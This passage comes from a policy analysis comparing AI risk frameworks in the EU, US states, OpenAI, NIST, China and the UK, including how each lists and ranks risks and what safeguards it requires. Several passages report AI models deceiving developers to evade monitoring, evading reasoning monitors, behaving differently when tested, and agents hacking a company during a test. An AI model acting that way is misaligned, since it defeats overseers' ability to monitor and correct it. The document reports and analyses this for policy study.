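CDT, a digital rights organisation, made the most detailed legal objection in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It argued that the drafters had read the Act too narrowly. In its view, they had limited the list to risks that arise strictly from high-impact capabilities, which excluded harms the Act itself mentions, such as bias and loss of privacy. CDT also pointed out that the 2025 International AI Safety Report calls privacy and environmental risks systemic. This part of the argument is weak because the report uses "systemic" in its society-wide sense, not the Act's.

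The drafters partly answered this in the third draft, where they warned that leaving a risk out of the Code's specific measures did not free a company from its duty to assess it. The chairs gave a fuller answer in a statement published with the final Code. They wrote that the core of the Act's definition is a risk's link to the most advanced capabilities, and they asked the Commission to make clear that the duties cover only such risks.

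On this reading, discrimination doesn't fit well. A mediocre model that screens job applications can reject people for their ethnicity as easily as an excellent one, and the second draft had attributed the risk to a model's "propensities" rather than its capabilities. Manipulation isn't a perfect fit either, since older models can also write propaganda. The drafters presumably kept it because better models could be much more effective at it, for example by adapting to each person over a long conversation. That is a reasonable judgement, though the wording of the Act doesn't require it.

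Companies had been pressing for changes too. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* noted that several large developers had said they would not sign the previous version, and that trade bodies were still dissatisfied with the third draft. Because a voluntary code needs signatures, these threats had some force. The result looks a little like a lowest-common-denominator framework, which keeps only what every party can accept, though the drafters might have removed discrimination on legal grounds anyway, and they kept the release condition for the most dangerous risks. If company pressure did weaken the code here, it weakened the treatment of a diffuse harm rather than a tail risk.

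*The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the human rights organisation WITNESS, called the final version more balanced than earlier ones but said the Commission had still put private companies' interests first. The last column of the table shows the improvement, as companies must now consider risks to rights and the environment, though they aren't required to find any.

### Enforcing an open list

The Code is voluntary, but assessing and reducing systemic risk is a legal duty. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission's AI Office that it complies in some other way. The AI Act let the Commission start fining providers of general-purpose models in August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory that departs from the Code can be fined only if it also breaks the Act.

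Signatories give the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model before release. An official can easily see if a report contains no tests for biological weapons. Showing that a company wrongly judged a privacy risk not to be systemic is much harder, because the official has to repeat the company's analysis and defend a different conclusion. In 2025, the drafters' chairs thought the office's AI safety unit should grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They had written the Code for 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could soon pass the computing threshold. With too few staff, the office would probably check the four compulsory risks and accept companies' judgments about the others.

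### More than 50 people in a single incident

California took a different approach in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026. The law has no open list. It applies to "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

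- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere, harm from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model working with other software when the model contributes little to it.

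Suppose a model gives expert help with nerve gas to a terrorist, and the attack kills 51 people. That is large enough to count, but if a chatbot's bad advice about medicines killed 5,000 people, each after a separate conversation, those deaths would not count, although there would be almost a hundred times as many.

Bad medical advice isn't on the list of three routes either, but the single-incident rule also affects harms that are. Suppose AI agents, acting without supervision, trick 100,000 people out of $20,000 each. The total loss of $2 billion exceeds the threshold if the whole campaign is one incident, but if each theft is a separate incident, every one falls short by a factor of 50,000. California's list of definitions doesn't include "incident" on its own, so a regulator or court might have to decide how much of a campaign counts as one incident.

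The rule can also prioritize risks very differently from expected loss. A 1% chance of 51 deaths has an expected toll of about half a death, roughly a ten-thousandth of 5,000 certain deaths. The law doesn't specify how likely a risk must be to count as "material", but a company could well have to plan for the 1% risk without having to mention the 5,000 certain deaths.

There are decent reasons for limiting the law to single incidents. Investigators can usually work out what a model contributed to one attack, whereas thousands of separate deaths will each have partly different causes. Other laws, including those on product liability and fraud, already cover many separate harms. The case for the limit is strongest when victims know what happened to them and have lost enough to sue. It is weaker if a model slightly raises the risk of suicide among millions of users, because no family could easily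 show that its own loss was one of the extra deaths.

The three routes also exclude some harms that happen all at once. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directs the attack and uses the model to write its code, even $5 billion of damage seems to fall outside the definition, unless the model also evades someone's control. Europe's Code covers this case because its test is whether a model enables attacks, whoever directs them. In its findings, the California legislature attributed the danger to "malicious uses and malfunctions", the old pair of misuse and accidents, which leaves out structural risk.

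California sets a lower threshold for reporting. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control that injures even one person. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, even if no one is hurt, when the deception shows materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't apply to deception in a test designed to provoke it. The state can therefore learn of a danger long before 50 people die, but only if that kind of danger is already on the list.

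### New York and Illinois

The threshold of 50 deaths has no obvious scientific basis. An earlier version of California's bill used 100, according to a State Assembly analysis. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also began with 100. But the governor thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and had already agreed on changes with the legislature. Those amendments, signed in March 2026, brought the law into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

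The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition almost word for word. It adds that a fall in the value of shares is not damage to property, so an AI-driven stock market crash could wipe out far more than $1 billion without meeting the bar. Illinois followed in July with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, whose definition is "virtually identical" to the other two, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) put it. The three laws differ mainly in what they require companies to do:

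| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force from** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| **Minimum harm** | More than 50 people, or $1 billion in property | The same, without lost share value | The same as California |
| **Deadline to report an incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Yearly independent audit** | No | No | From 2028 |

All three laws require developers to tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours about any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The strictest duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times Europe's threshold. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.

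None of the three laws sets out which safeguards a framework must contain. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company's own release condition can become legally binding, because the company has to follow its published framework. But the company can also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

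Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's audits are meant to fill that gap, and it is the first state to require them, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). Auditors cannot have a financial interest in the company or a fee that depends on what they find. But they judge whether the company has met the law's requirements, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it.

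Penalties are modest for companies of this size. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The first-violation maximum is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any large developer the law covers.

These laws count against the hypothesis that broader frameworks need weaker safeguards. The states kept to a narrow list of catastrophes and required mostly general safeguards: publication, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits. Europe's Code has a wider list, which includes manipulation and treats risks to rights as candidates, yet it also sets a condition for release. Different legislatures wrote these rules under different political pressures, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of breadth, but it does show that a short list doesn't guarantee strict rules.

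### What OpenAI wrote for the regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as both the company's safety framework under California law and the public summary of the one it needs under the EU Code. It defines systemic risk broadly enough to include the catastrophic risks in California's law, but its four risk categories are the four that the EU Code makes compulsory. One of them is manipulation, so the topic returned a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework.

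OpenAI lists no fifth category. It may have considered privacy, discrimination and the rest and concluded that none was systemic, but its public summary doesn't discuss them. One company's summary is limited evidence, but it is what one would expect if companies have little reason to add to the compulsory list. Whether these harms are neglected depends on Europe's other laws. Data protection and anti-discrimination law cover many of them, although mostly by regulating the organisations that use models rather than those that build them.

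The four categories get very different treatment:

| Risk | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological and chemical weapons** | Two thresholds | Three tiers |
| **Cyberattacks** | Two thresholds | Three tiers |
| **Nuclear and radiological weapons** | Research category | Listed, without a tier of their own |
| **Loss of control** | Thresholds for self-improvement, and research categories | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
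| **Manipulation** | Removed in 2025 | Listed, without described tiers |

For biological, chemical and cyber risks, the upper two tiers closely match OpenAI's existing High and Critical thresholds. The new lowest tier mostly covers models that add little to what people can already find or do. For these risks, the law seems to have changed the documentation but not the safeguards.

OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and doesn't describe a level of ability that would trigger any action. It argues that the best remedies for many of these risks apply to the whole system, such as monitoring after release, rather than testing the model beforehand. This is partly right, because only monitoring can reveal that someone is running 10,000 accounts. But monitoring can't delay a release, and it finds a campaign only after it has begun.

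OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is also hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires capability tiers for all four compulsory risks and allows other criteria only for the remaining risks. The Code also requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of every risk they identify, while OpenAI writes that it currently makes these estimates for the other three categories. The full version sent to the AI Office may contain more than the public summary. But tiers for manipulation are possible, since Google's own policy includes an exploratory one.

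Nothing in the document shows that listing manipulation changed any safeguard. When OpenAI removed persuasion, it said it would keep investigating influence operations, and monitoring after release is much the same activity. The document has a general rule that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, but without a tier for manipulation, nobody outside the company can tell what level is unacceptable. The listing gives the AI Office something to ask about, which may matter later.

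OpenAI also lists nuclear weapons without giving them a tier of their own, although they are about as clear a tail risk as there is. Its reasons are much the same as when it moved them to its research categories. For both nuclear weapons and diffuse harms, the company lists the risk because the law names it, then explains why it can't yet measure it. The lack of a tier is therefore not enough to conclude that OpenAI takes tail risks seriously and treats diffuse harms as a formality.

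The strongest evidence that the law has had an effect concerns loss of control. The new document sets tiers for abilities that OpenAI's own policy mostly keeps in its research categories. A model reaches the second tier if it can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning, and the third if monitoring can no longer rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI warns that most of this may change substantially, and it doesn't set out a specific safeguard for each tier. Even so, it has publicly described what a dangerous result would look like, which it hasn't done for manipulation.

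OpenAI named this framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as the one that California requires it to follow. The new document omits the older one's rule on halting development at the Critical level. If OpenAI broke that rule, it might therefore violate its own policy but not its commitments under state law. OpenAI presumably intends to keep following both documents, since it describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

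### A low legal bar and a high company bar

If OpenAI's own bar of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars means at least 2,000 people and $200 billion, it is 40 times as high as the states' for people and 200 times as high for money. The two also imply different rates of exchange. The states set $1 billion beside 50 casualties, or $20 million each, about a fifth of the rate that OpenAI's figures suggest. Some invented cases show where the different rules lead:

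| Case | US state laws | OpenAI's own policy | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chemical attack with expert AI help kills 60 people** | Counts | Below the bar | Compulsory |
| **AI evades control and kills 5,000 people at once** | Counts | Above the bar | Compulsory |
| **Gang uses AI in a cyberattack that does $5 billion of damage** | Probably doesn't count | Below the bar | Compulsory |
| **Chatbots distort a national election** | Doesn't count | Removed in 2025 | Compulsory |
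| **Medical advice kills 5,000 people separately** | Doesn't count | Doubtful | Company decides |
| **Hiring models reject a minority across Europe** | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Company decides |

For weapons, the gap between the bars matters less than it looks, because OpenAI's thresholds refer to what a model can do. A model that helps a novice make nerve gas crosses the same threshold whether the likely toll is 60 deaths or 6,000. The gap matters more for harms that don't need a very capable model. A cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage to one badly defended company might succeed with help that OpenAI places in its lowest tier, for which the Frontier Governance Framework describes no particular safeguard.

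A low bar also leaves a company free to prioritize among the risks above it. The Code calls for scrutiny proportionate to the risk, and the states let each developer set priorities in its framework. A company can still work on preventing pandemics before attacks that would kill 60 people, and it should if the two are about equally likely and equally easy to prevent.

The laws probably affect the order of work more through their deadlines. A developer that sells in all these places must send Europe a report before each release, California a summary of risks from internal use (normally every three months), and New York an incident report within 72 hours. If it has only a few people who can test models, they will have to finish the tests needed for those documents first. A study of whether the same model makes users dependent on it, or pushes down wages, has no deadline unless the company decides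 that the risk is systemic, so it could easily wait until after the release, even if the staff believed it was the larger problem.

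## National and international frameworks that leave the ranking to others

Voluntary government guidance can cover more risks than a law, because adding a risk to the list doesn't oblige anyone to test for it. American, Chinese and international frameworks do this by putting misuse, accidents and structural harms in one document, and they mostly leave readers to decide which matter most. The British government scores the risks of sudden national emergencies, but it groups AI with slow problems, which it doesn't score.

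### NIST's twelve risks

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from NIST, the US federal standards agency, is voluntary guidance for anyone who designs, develops, uses or evaluates AI. NIST later added a profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), that applies the framework to generative AI. The profile lists twelve risks alphabetically rather than by priority, which is why chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons come first.

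In a footnote, NIST suggests one way to group the twelve by cause:

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| **Malfunctions** | Confident false statements; dangerous or violent recommendations; privacy; untraceable third-party components; bias and homogenisation |
| **Misuse** | CBRN weapons; privacy; overreliance and emotional entanglement; obscene or abusive content; unreliable information; cyberattacks |
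| **Societal risks** | Privacy; environmental impacts; intellectual property |

Privacy appears in all three groups, and overreliance is listed under misuse even though it can occur without anyone intending harm. NIST offers the grouping only as a possibility and doesn't use it to organise the profile.

Despite the apparent breadth of NIST's list, none of its twelve entries covers job losses, one of the largest diffuse harms. NIST mentions labour markets only as an example of a risk that goes beyond any single system. Loss of control, one of the most discussed tail risks, has no entry either. NIST limited the profile to risks with existing empirical evidence and left out "speculative risks" that might come from more advanced systems.

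NIST included biological weapons under the evidence rule, even though the research it cites had found that chatbots gave attackers minimal help beyond an ordinary search engine. Perhaps it was enough that researchers had run the experiments. By that standard, there is a stronger case for including loss of control now than in 2024, since OpenAI's agents have hacked another company during a test. NIST said later updates might add risks.

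The profile gives users very little help with priorities. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and says organisations "may" wish to allocate resources by severity and likelihood, but it doesn't estimate either for any of the twelve risks. A company has to make its own estimates, then choose among the suggested actions, of which *Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) and AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* counts more than 200.

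NIST says its suggested actions mainly address governance, tracing where content comes from, testing before release, and disclosing incidents. The public working group that advised NIST considered only these four subjects. The actions are useful against many risks, but NIST didn't choose them by asking which risks were largest.

NIST is more careful about the baseline for measuring harm than Saeri and colleagues' survey, which let experts choose their own. NIST acknowledges that choosing a baseline is difficult for biased systems, and it concentrates on examples in which someone ends up worse off than they would have been without any AI. This makes it much clearer what counts as harm, but it doesn't help anyone compare that harm with a cyberattack.

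### Three subjects to take out

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which told NIST to revise the main framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. If NIST also applied the instruction to the generative AI profile, the change would affect at least three of the profile's twelve risks: unreliable information, bias and environmental impacts.

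All three are largely diffuse harms. NIST's briefing *Artificial Intelligence Update* (March 2026) lists the agency's other tasks under the plan, including national security evaluations of AI models, work on detecting deepfakes, and standards for high-security data centres. So although NIST leaves users to rank the harms, the White House has strongly influenced which harms it lists and what its staff work on.

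This is some evidence that diffuse harms are easier to remove from a framework than catastrophic ones. In the same year, the drafters of Europe's Code made it optional to consider discrimination. But the American decision was openly political, and it doesn't show that short lists or a focus on catastrophic risks lead drafters to neglect diffuse harms. It may also change less in practice than it seems to, because American employers can still be sued over discriminatory hiring software whether or not NIST mentions discrimination.

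More than a year after the plan, the notice on NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) still described the revision as in progress. Meanwhile, in April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile that will point critical infrastructure operators to specific practices. This gives those operators a kind of priority, since they will get tailored advice before most other sectors do.

In August NIST released a draft method for evaluating AI systems, with comments open until October. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that organisations would build their own assessments instead of all using the same tests. A hospital and a bank need different tests, but an organisation that decides which of its risks matter most and how to test for them could easily get good results without being safe.

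### China's classes of risk

China's framework comes from TC260, a national standards committee. The first version had two classes of risk, those inherent in the technology and those from its application (DLA Piper, *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework*, 2024). Version 2.0, published in September 2025, added a third for the wider effects of using AI, such as changes in employment.

These classes don't match misuse, accident and structural risk very well. A terrorist who uses a chatbot to plan an attack and a hospital that uses one carelessly both create risks from application, though only the terrorist means harm. Loss of control is also hard to place, because it could begin with a flaw in a model and become dangerous only once people give the model something to do. The 2024 version listed it with discrimination among the ethical risks of applying AI.

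*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and identifies loss of control and the abuse of open-source models as growing concerns in the new version of China's framework. China has widened the framework to include jobs while also paying more attention to a possible catastrophe. This counts somewhat against the idea that adding diffuse harms to a list must lower the priority of tail risks, although a mention in a framework is a weak measure of attention.

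China has also begun to address how to weight risks. Version 2.0 of its AI safety framework is "exploring risk grading methods", according to the official announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. A summary on Longterm Wiki describes a non-binding rubric for grading risks, which regulators can adapt to their sectors. The safety guidelines, however, are ordered by the stages of an AI system's life, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains, so a developer who works through them will deal with design before deployment, whatever the relative size of the risks.

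Leaving the ranking to sector regulators differs meaningfully from the American approach. A banking regulator can see that forty banks depend on the same model, which a single bank is unlikely to consider when it ranks its own risks. But the regulator has no way to compare a banking collapse with a pandemic, and several regulators could each give the top grade to the worst problem in their own sector.

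### The international report's reasons for not ranking

*International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't rank malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, mainly because Bengio and colleagues set out to synthesise scientific evidence for policymakers without recommending specific policies. A ranking would come very close to a recommendation, because a government told that biological weapons matter more than job losses would more or less know where to spend its money.

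A ranking would also have made agreement harder. The report credits, among others, Sayash Kapoor, who considers estimates of existential risk too unreliable to guide policy, and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. People with such different starting points can agree that a model behaved differently in a test without agreeing on how worrying that is.

But the governments behind the report wanted it for a purpose that requires weighting the risks. Barnold Law (2026) quotes the explanation that understanding the risks clearly will let institutions act "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". NIST uses nearly the same words. Neither the report nor NIST provides the severities and likelihoods, and Saeri and colleagues' survey is one of the few other places readers could look for them.

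What readers get instead is evidence, and its strength varies a lot:

- Malicious use has the most direct evidence. Fraudsters increasingly use deepfakes, as ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report* notes, and many of the tools are cheap, anonymous and easy to use. Underground markets also sell ready-made AI tools for cyberattacks, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.
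- For malfunctions, the evidence is mixed. Fabricated facts have become less common, but some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour. In February 2026, months before the Hugging Face hack, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet cause a full loss of control but were improving at relevant skills.
- The evidence on systemic risks is early and disputed. Overall employment had not changed noticeably, while demand had fallen for people early in their careers in exposed occupations such as writing. Economists disagree substantially about what happens next.

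A busy official who reads an unranked summary of evidence may well start with deepfake fraud, because it is the best documented harm. That would be a mistake if the official took strong evidence to mean high importance, since rare catastrophes and slow harms leave little data early on. Such a summary can therefore favour frequent harms even if its writers tried to be neutral.

### How Britain scores an emergency

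The British government has ranked national risks since 2008. Its National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment and covers "acute" risks, which are distinct events that may need an emergency response. The 2026 edition lists 95, from pandemics to floods, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026).

A department or another public body owns each risk and writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for it. Officials then score the scenario's likelihood and its impact from 1 to 5. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives these bands:

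| Score | Deaths | Economic cost | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1–8 | Millions of pounds | Under 0.2% |
| **2** | 9–40 | Tens of millions | 0.2–1% |
| **3** | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions | 1–5% |
| **4** | 201–1,000 | Billions | 5–25% |
| **5** | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions | Over 25% |

British officials score seven kinds of impact, including deaths, cost, essential services, public behaviour, security and the environment, then combine the scores into one number. Outside experts challenge the results. On deaths alone, an attack that killed 51 people would count as a "catastrophic risk" in California but score 3, or "moderate", in Britain.

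The cause of a risk affects its score. Officials assess accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious threats over only two, because the threats change faster. Suppose a cyberattack has a 10% chance of happening in two years and an industrial accident has a 10% chance in five. Both score 4. If the threat of attack stayed constant, its chance over five years would be 1 − 0.9^2.5, or about 23%, more than double that of the accident. If the attack's two-year chance were 11%, its five-year chance would be just over 25%, and it would score 5 if assessed over that period.

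Assessing misuse over a shorter period than accidents is sensible for forecasting, but it makes misuse look less likely than it would over the same period. For risks with different causes, the common scale doesn't quite allow the "like-for-like comparison" the government says it does.

Officials also discount highly unlikely variations before they write each scenario, so the worst version of a pandemic never gets a score. The top band for deaths is open-ended, so a disaster with 2,000 deaths and one with 200,000 both get a 5. Even so, catastrophic risks can still rank high in a register that includes heatwaves, strikes and blocked ports. A pandemic scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and it comes first in the government's list of the most significant risks.

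### Why Britain split its list

Until 2020 the register also included "chronic" risks, long-term problems that erode the economy, security or way of life. The government removed them from the 2023 edition. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* attributes the change to an outside review by the Royal Academy of Engineering, and names AI and climate change among the risks that moved.

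The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* says the change was meant to make the register more useful to emergency planners. A fire service can rehearse for a flood but can do little about an ageing population. The government also thought that scoring likelihood and impact worked less well for problems without a clear beginning or end. It makes little sense, for example, to estimate the probability that climate change will "occur" in the next five years.

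In July 2025, the UK government published a separate document on chronic risks, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. It covers 26 risks but does not score them. For each one, officials gathered evidence, ran workshops on possible futures and mapped connections with other risks. They also gave examples of mitigations, but warned that these "may not represent current government policy".

AI is one of the 26. Its four-page entry covers all three causes of harm: criminals who use AI for fraud, systems that produce biased results, and a possible arms race between countries. It also covers job losses, lower tax revenue, energy use and unequal access to the technology. Other entries deal with disinformation and the dominance of large technology companies, both of which the officials connect to AI. Structural risk is covered better here than by NIST, but there are no deadlines or release conditions.

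The document also connects AI to two acute risks, cyberattacks and CBRN attacks. Departments updating the acute register must now show how chronic risks such as AI make emergencies worse. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, complained in 2023 that the acute list left out AI, although AI could worsen accidents, cyberattacks and disinformation. The new duty addresses much of that complaint.

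So far the results are mostly digital risks. Defence Online (2026) counted seven new risks in the 2026 register, which the government presented partly as a response to AI's effect on cyberattacks. The additions include attacks on water systems and data centres, a large IT failure, and interference in democracy. The two kinds of attack each have a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The entry on democracy includes a worsening of "the online information space", so a list of emergencies now includes a diffuse harm.

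### The missing entry for loss of control

Loss of control doesn't fit either document well. The AI chapter of the chronic risks analysis never mentions it. In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include it. In the Cabinet Office's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) replied that the existing register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that loss-of-control scenarios were in a separate AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The guide to the July edition still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk.

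Yet an AI system that escaped its developer and attacked a power grid would be a sudden event that needed an emergency response, which is how the government defines an acute risk. Other parts of the state already treat it as one. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, warned in October 2025 about autonomous systems that might evade human control. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, the government had also commissioned RAND to study how to prepare for such an emergency. RAND recommended a shared definition of loss of control, agreed ways to detect it, and plans for containing it quickly.

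The scoring method might be part of the difficulty. For malicious risks, officials weigh an attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. In the Hugging Face hack, AI agents attacked a company without any person telling them to, so there was no human intent to assess. Officials could score such a case as an accident, over five years, but they would need data or models for something with almost no history. Leaving it out of the acute register is understandable, but local emergency planners work from that register and so have no scenario to rehearse.

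The British system separates chronic from acute risks, so slow harms are not scored against floods. This works less well for AI, which can do both sudden and gradual damage. The 2025 register described its implications as "spanning chronic and acute risks". Officials can also update the acute assessments whenever the evidence changes, and they published new editions in 2025 and 2026. They call the chronic analysis a snapshot and promise only to publish another before the end of the current Parliament.

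The frameworks compare as follows:

| Framework | What it lists | What it weights | What comes first | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NIST profile** | Twelve risks with existing evidence | Nothing | Alphabetical order | Each organisation |
| **China's Framework 2.0** | Risks in AI, its use and its wider effects | Grading at an early stage | Stages of development | Regulators can adapt the grading |
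| **International report** | Misuse, malfunctions, systemic risks | Nothing explicit | No order of importance | Governments and other readers |
| **UK register** | 95 possible emergencies | Likelihood and impact | Highest scores | Departments, after expert challenge |
| **UK chronic analysis** | 26 long-term problems | Nothing | No order of importance | Policymakers in each area |

### What users can and can't rank

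There are good reasons to leave the ranking open. The right weight for a risk can depend on the setting, as with privacy in schools, and an unranked list is easier to agree on. If the international report had needed a common ranking, its contributors might have kept only the risks they all took seriously and left out either job losses or loss of control.

When a framework leaves the ranking to its users, they may prioritize the harms that are easiest to manage. Model cards are some evidence of this, since developers wrote mostly about bias, toxicity and system failures and seldom about malicious use. This pattern can arise without laziness or dishonesty, because a developer can measure biased output in an afternoon but needs specialists to find out whether a model could help someone poison people.

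Even a conscientious organisation also cannot detect some harms on its own. NIST warns about many employers or lenders relying on the same model. Suppose each of three employers uses software that wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants. If the three programs make independent mistakes, the chance that all three will reject the same qualified applicant is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. If the employers share one model that makes the same mistake every time, the chance is 2%, 2,500 times as high. Each employer sees the same 2% error rate in both cases, so none has a reason to give the problem higher priority.

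Tail risks raise a similar problem because a company worth $1 billion can't lose much more than that, whether its product causes $2 billion of damage or $2 trillion. If it ranks risks by its own potential losses, it will treat those two disasters as about equal. NIST expects organisations to set priorities according to their own goals, resources and tolerance for risk, and for this kind of harm a company's tolerance can be far higher than the public's.

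So users are well placed to rank harms to their own customers and staff, but not the largest catastrophes or the harms that build up across a whole economy. Regulators who can see a whole sector could rank some of the harms that build up. Catastrophes that cross sectors need a government to compare them, as Britain's does for pandemics and power cuts. Britain could include loss of control over AI in that comparison by adding one scenario to its risk register.

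## Whether broad frameworks produce weak, general safeguards

A framework that doesn't rank its risks can still recommend safeguards, and the easiest to recommend to everyone are those that help a little with every risk. Critics of broad frameworks expect such safeguards to be weak, because few measures work against every risk on a long list and because the parties who must agree on a framework may settle for whatever the least willing of them can accept. A shorter list of risks would make suitable measures easier to find, but it wouldn't make a reluctant company more willing to accept them.

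### What a 20% cut is worth

Suppose a general safeguard cuts every risk by 20%, while a specific safeguard at the same cost cuts one risk by 60%. How much each saves depends on how the expected losses are distributed, even if they always add up to 120:

| Expected losses | General safeguard saves | Specific safeguard saves |
|---|---|---|
| **100, 10 and 10** | 24 | 60 |
| **40, 40 and 40** | 24 | 24 |
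| **30, 30, 30 and 30** | 24 | 18 |

If T is the total expected loss and L is the expected loss from the largest risk, the general safeguard prevents 0.2T and the specific one prevents 0.6L. The specific safeguard is therefore better whenever L is more than a third of T. If the loss is spread equally over more than three risks, the general safeguard is better. The cutoff depends on the percentages. If the specific safeguard cut its risk by only 40%, it would be better only when L was more than half of T.

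Listing more risks can change which safeguard looks better. Adding 19 risks of 10 each to the first row raises the total to 310, and the general safeguard then saves 62, slightly more than the specific one, even though the largest risk has not changed. If the 19 risks are real, the general safeguard is the right choice. If they are old risks under new names, as can happen when specialists divide up their own subject, the general safeguard still saves only 24, and the longer list has led to a worse decision.

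These sums also assume that someone knows which risk is the large one. Suppose a company knows that one of three risks has an expected loss of 100 and the other two have expected losses of 10 each, but doesn't know which is which. A specific safeguard against a risk picked at random saves 60 a third of the time and 6 otherwise, or 24 on average. The general safeguard saves 24 for certain, so a cautious company would choose it. But if the company had any evidence that one risk was more likely than the others to be the large one, a specific safeguard against that risk would save more on average. An unranked list, even a short one, can therefore lead its users to choose general safeguards because they don't know which risk is largest.

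A company that can afford two measures should often use one of each kind. In the first row, a specific safeguard reduces the largest loss from 100 to 40, leaving a total loss of 60. If the general safeguard removes 20% of that, it saves another 12, while a second specific safeguard, against one of the small risks, would save only 6.

### Safeguards that fit one cause

In practice, general safeguards reduce some risks more than others, and some do almost nothing about certain causes. A filter against biological misuse scans users' requests and the model's answers, and blocks dangerous material such as the genome sequence of a virus. Developers can also try "unlearning", which means removing a harmful ability from the model. Both measures address cases where someone asks a particular model for help, so neither would do anything about a race between developers or falling wages.

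Structural remedies change the situation of many organisations at once. A competition authority might block a merger that would leave one company in control of a market. A treaty might commit two rival states to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, so that neither fears falling behind if it holds back. These measures take years and need governments to act, and they wouldn't stop a terrorist who already had access to a capable model.

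Remedies for different causes of harm can also conflict. If competition policy brings more developers into the market, biosecurity officials have more models to worry about. If leading companies agree to slow down, a competition authority might well object. So fairly few measures help against misuse, accidents and structural harm alike, and many of those, such as audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection, can alert people to a danger but don't reduce it unless someone acts on the information.

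A framework can cover many risks without using the same safeguards for all of them. Europe's Code of Practice requires companies to write separate scenarios and run separate tests for each systemic risk. Google kept its thresholds for severe harms when it widened its policy to less severe ones. OpenAI kept nearly the same upper tiers for biological, chemical and cyber risks when it wrote its broader document for regulators, although that document omits the older policy's rule on halting development. The Google and OpenAI cases mostly count against the idea that covering more risks drives out specific safeguards.

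### What 76 experts thought would work

More measures may also work against many kinds of harm than critics suppose. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts about four of the risks that the EU's AI Act associates with the most capable models. These were disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias and discrimination, and a combined category of CBRN weapons and other serious threats to public health and safety.

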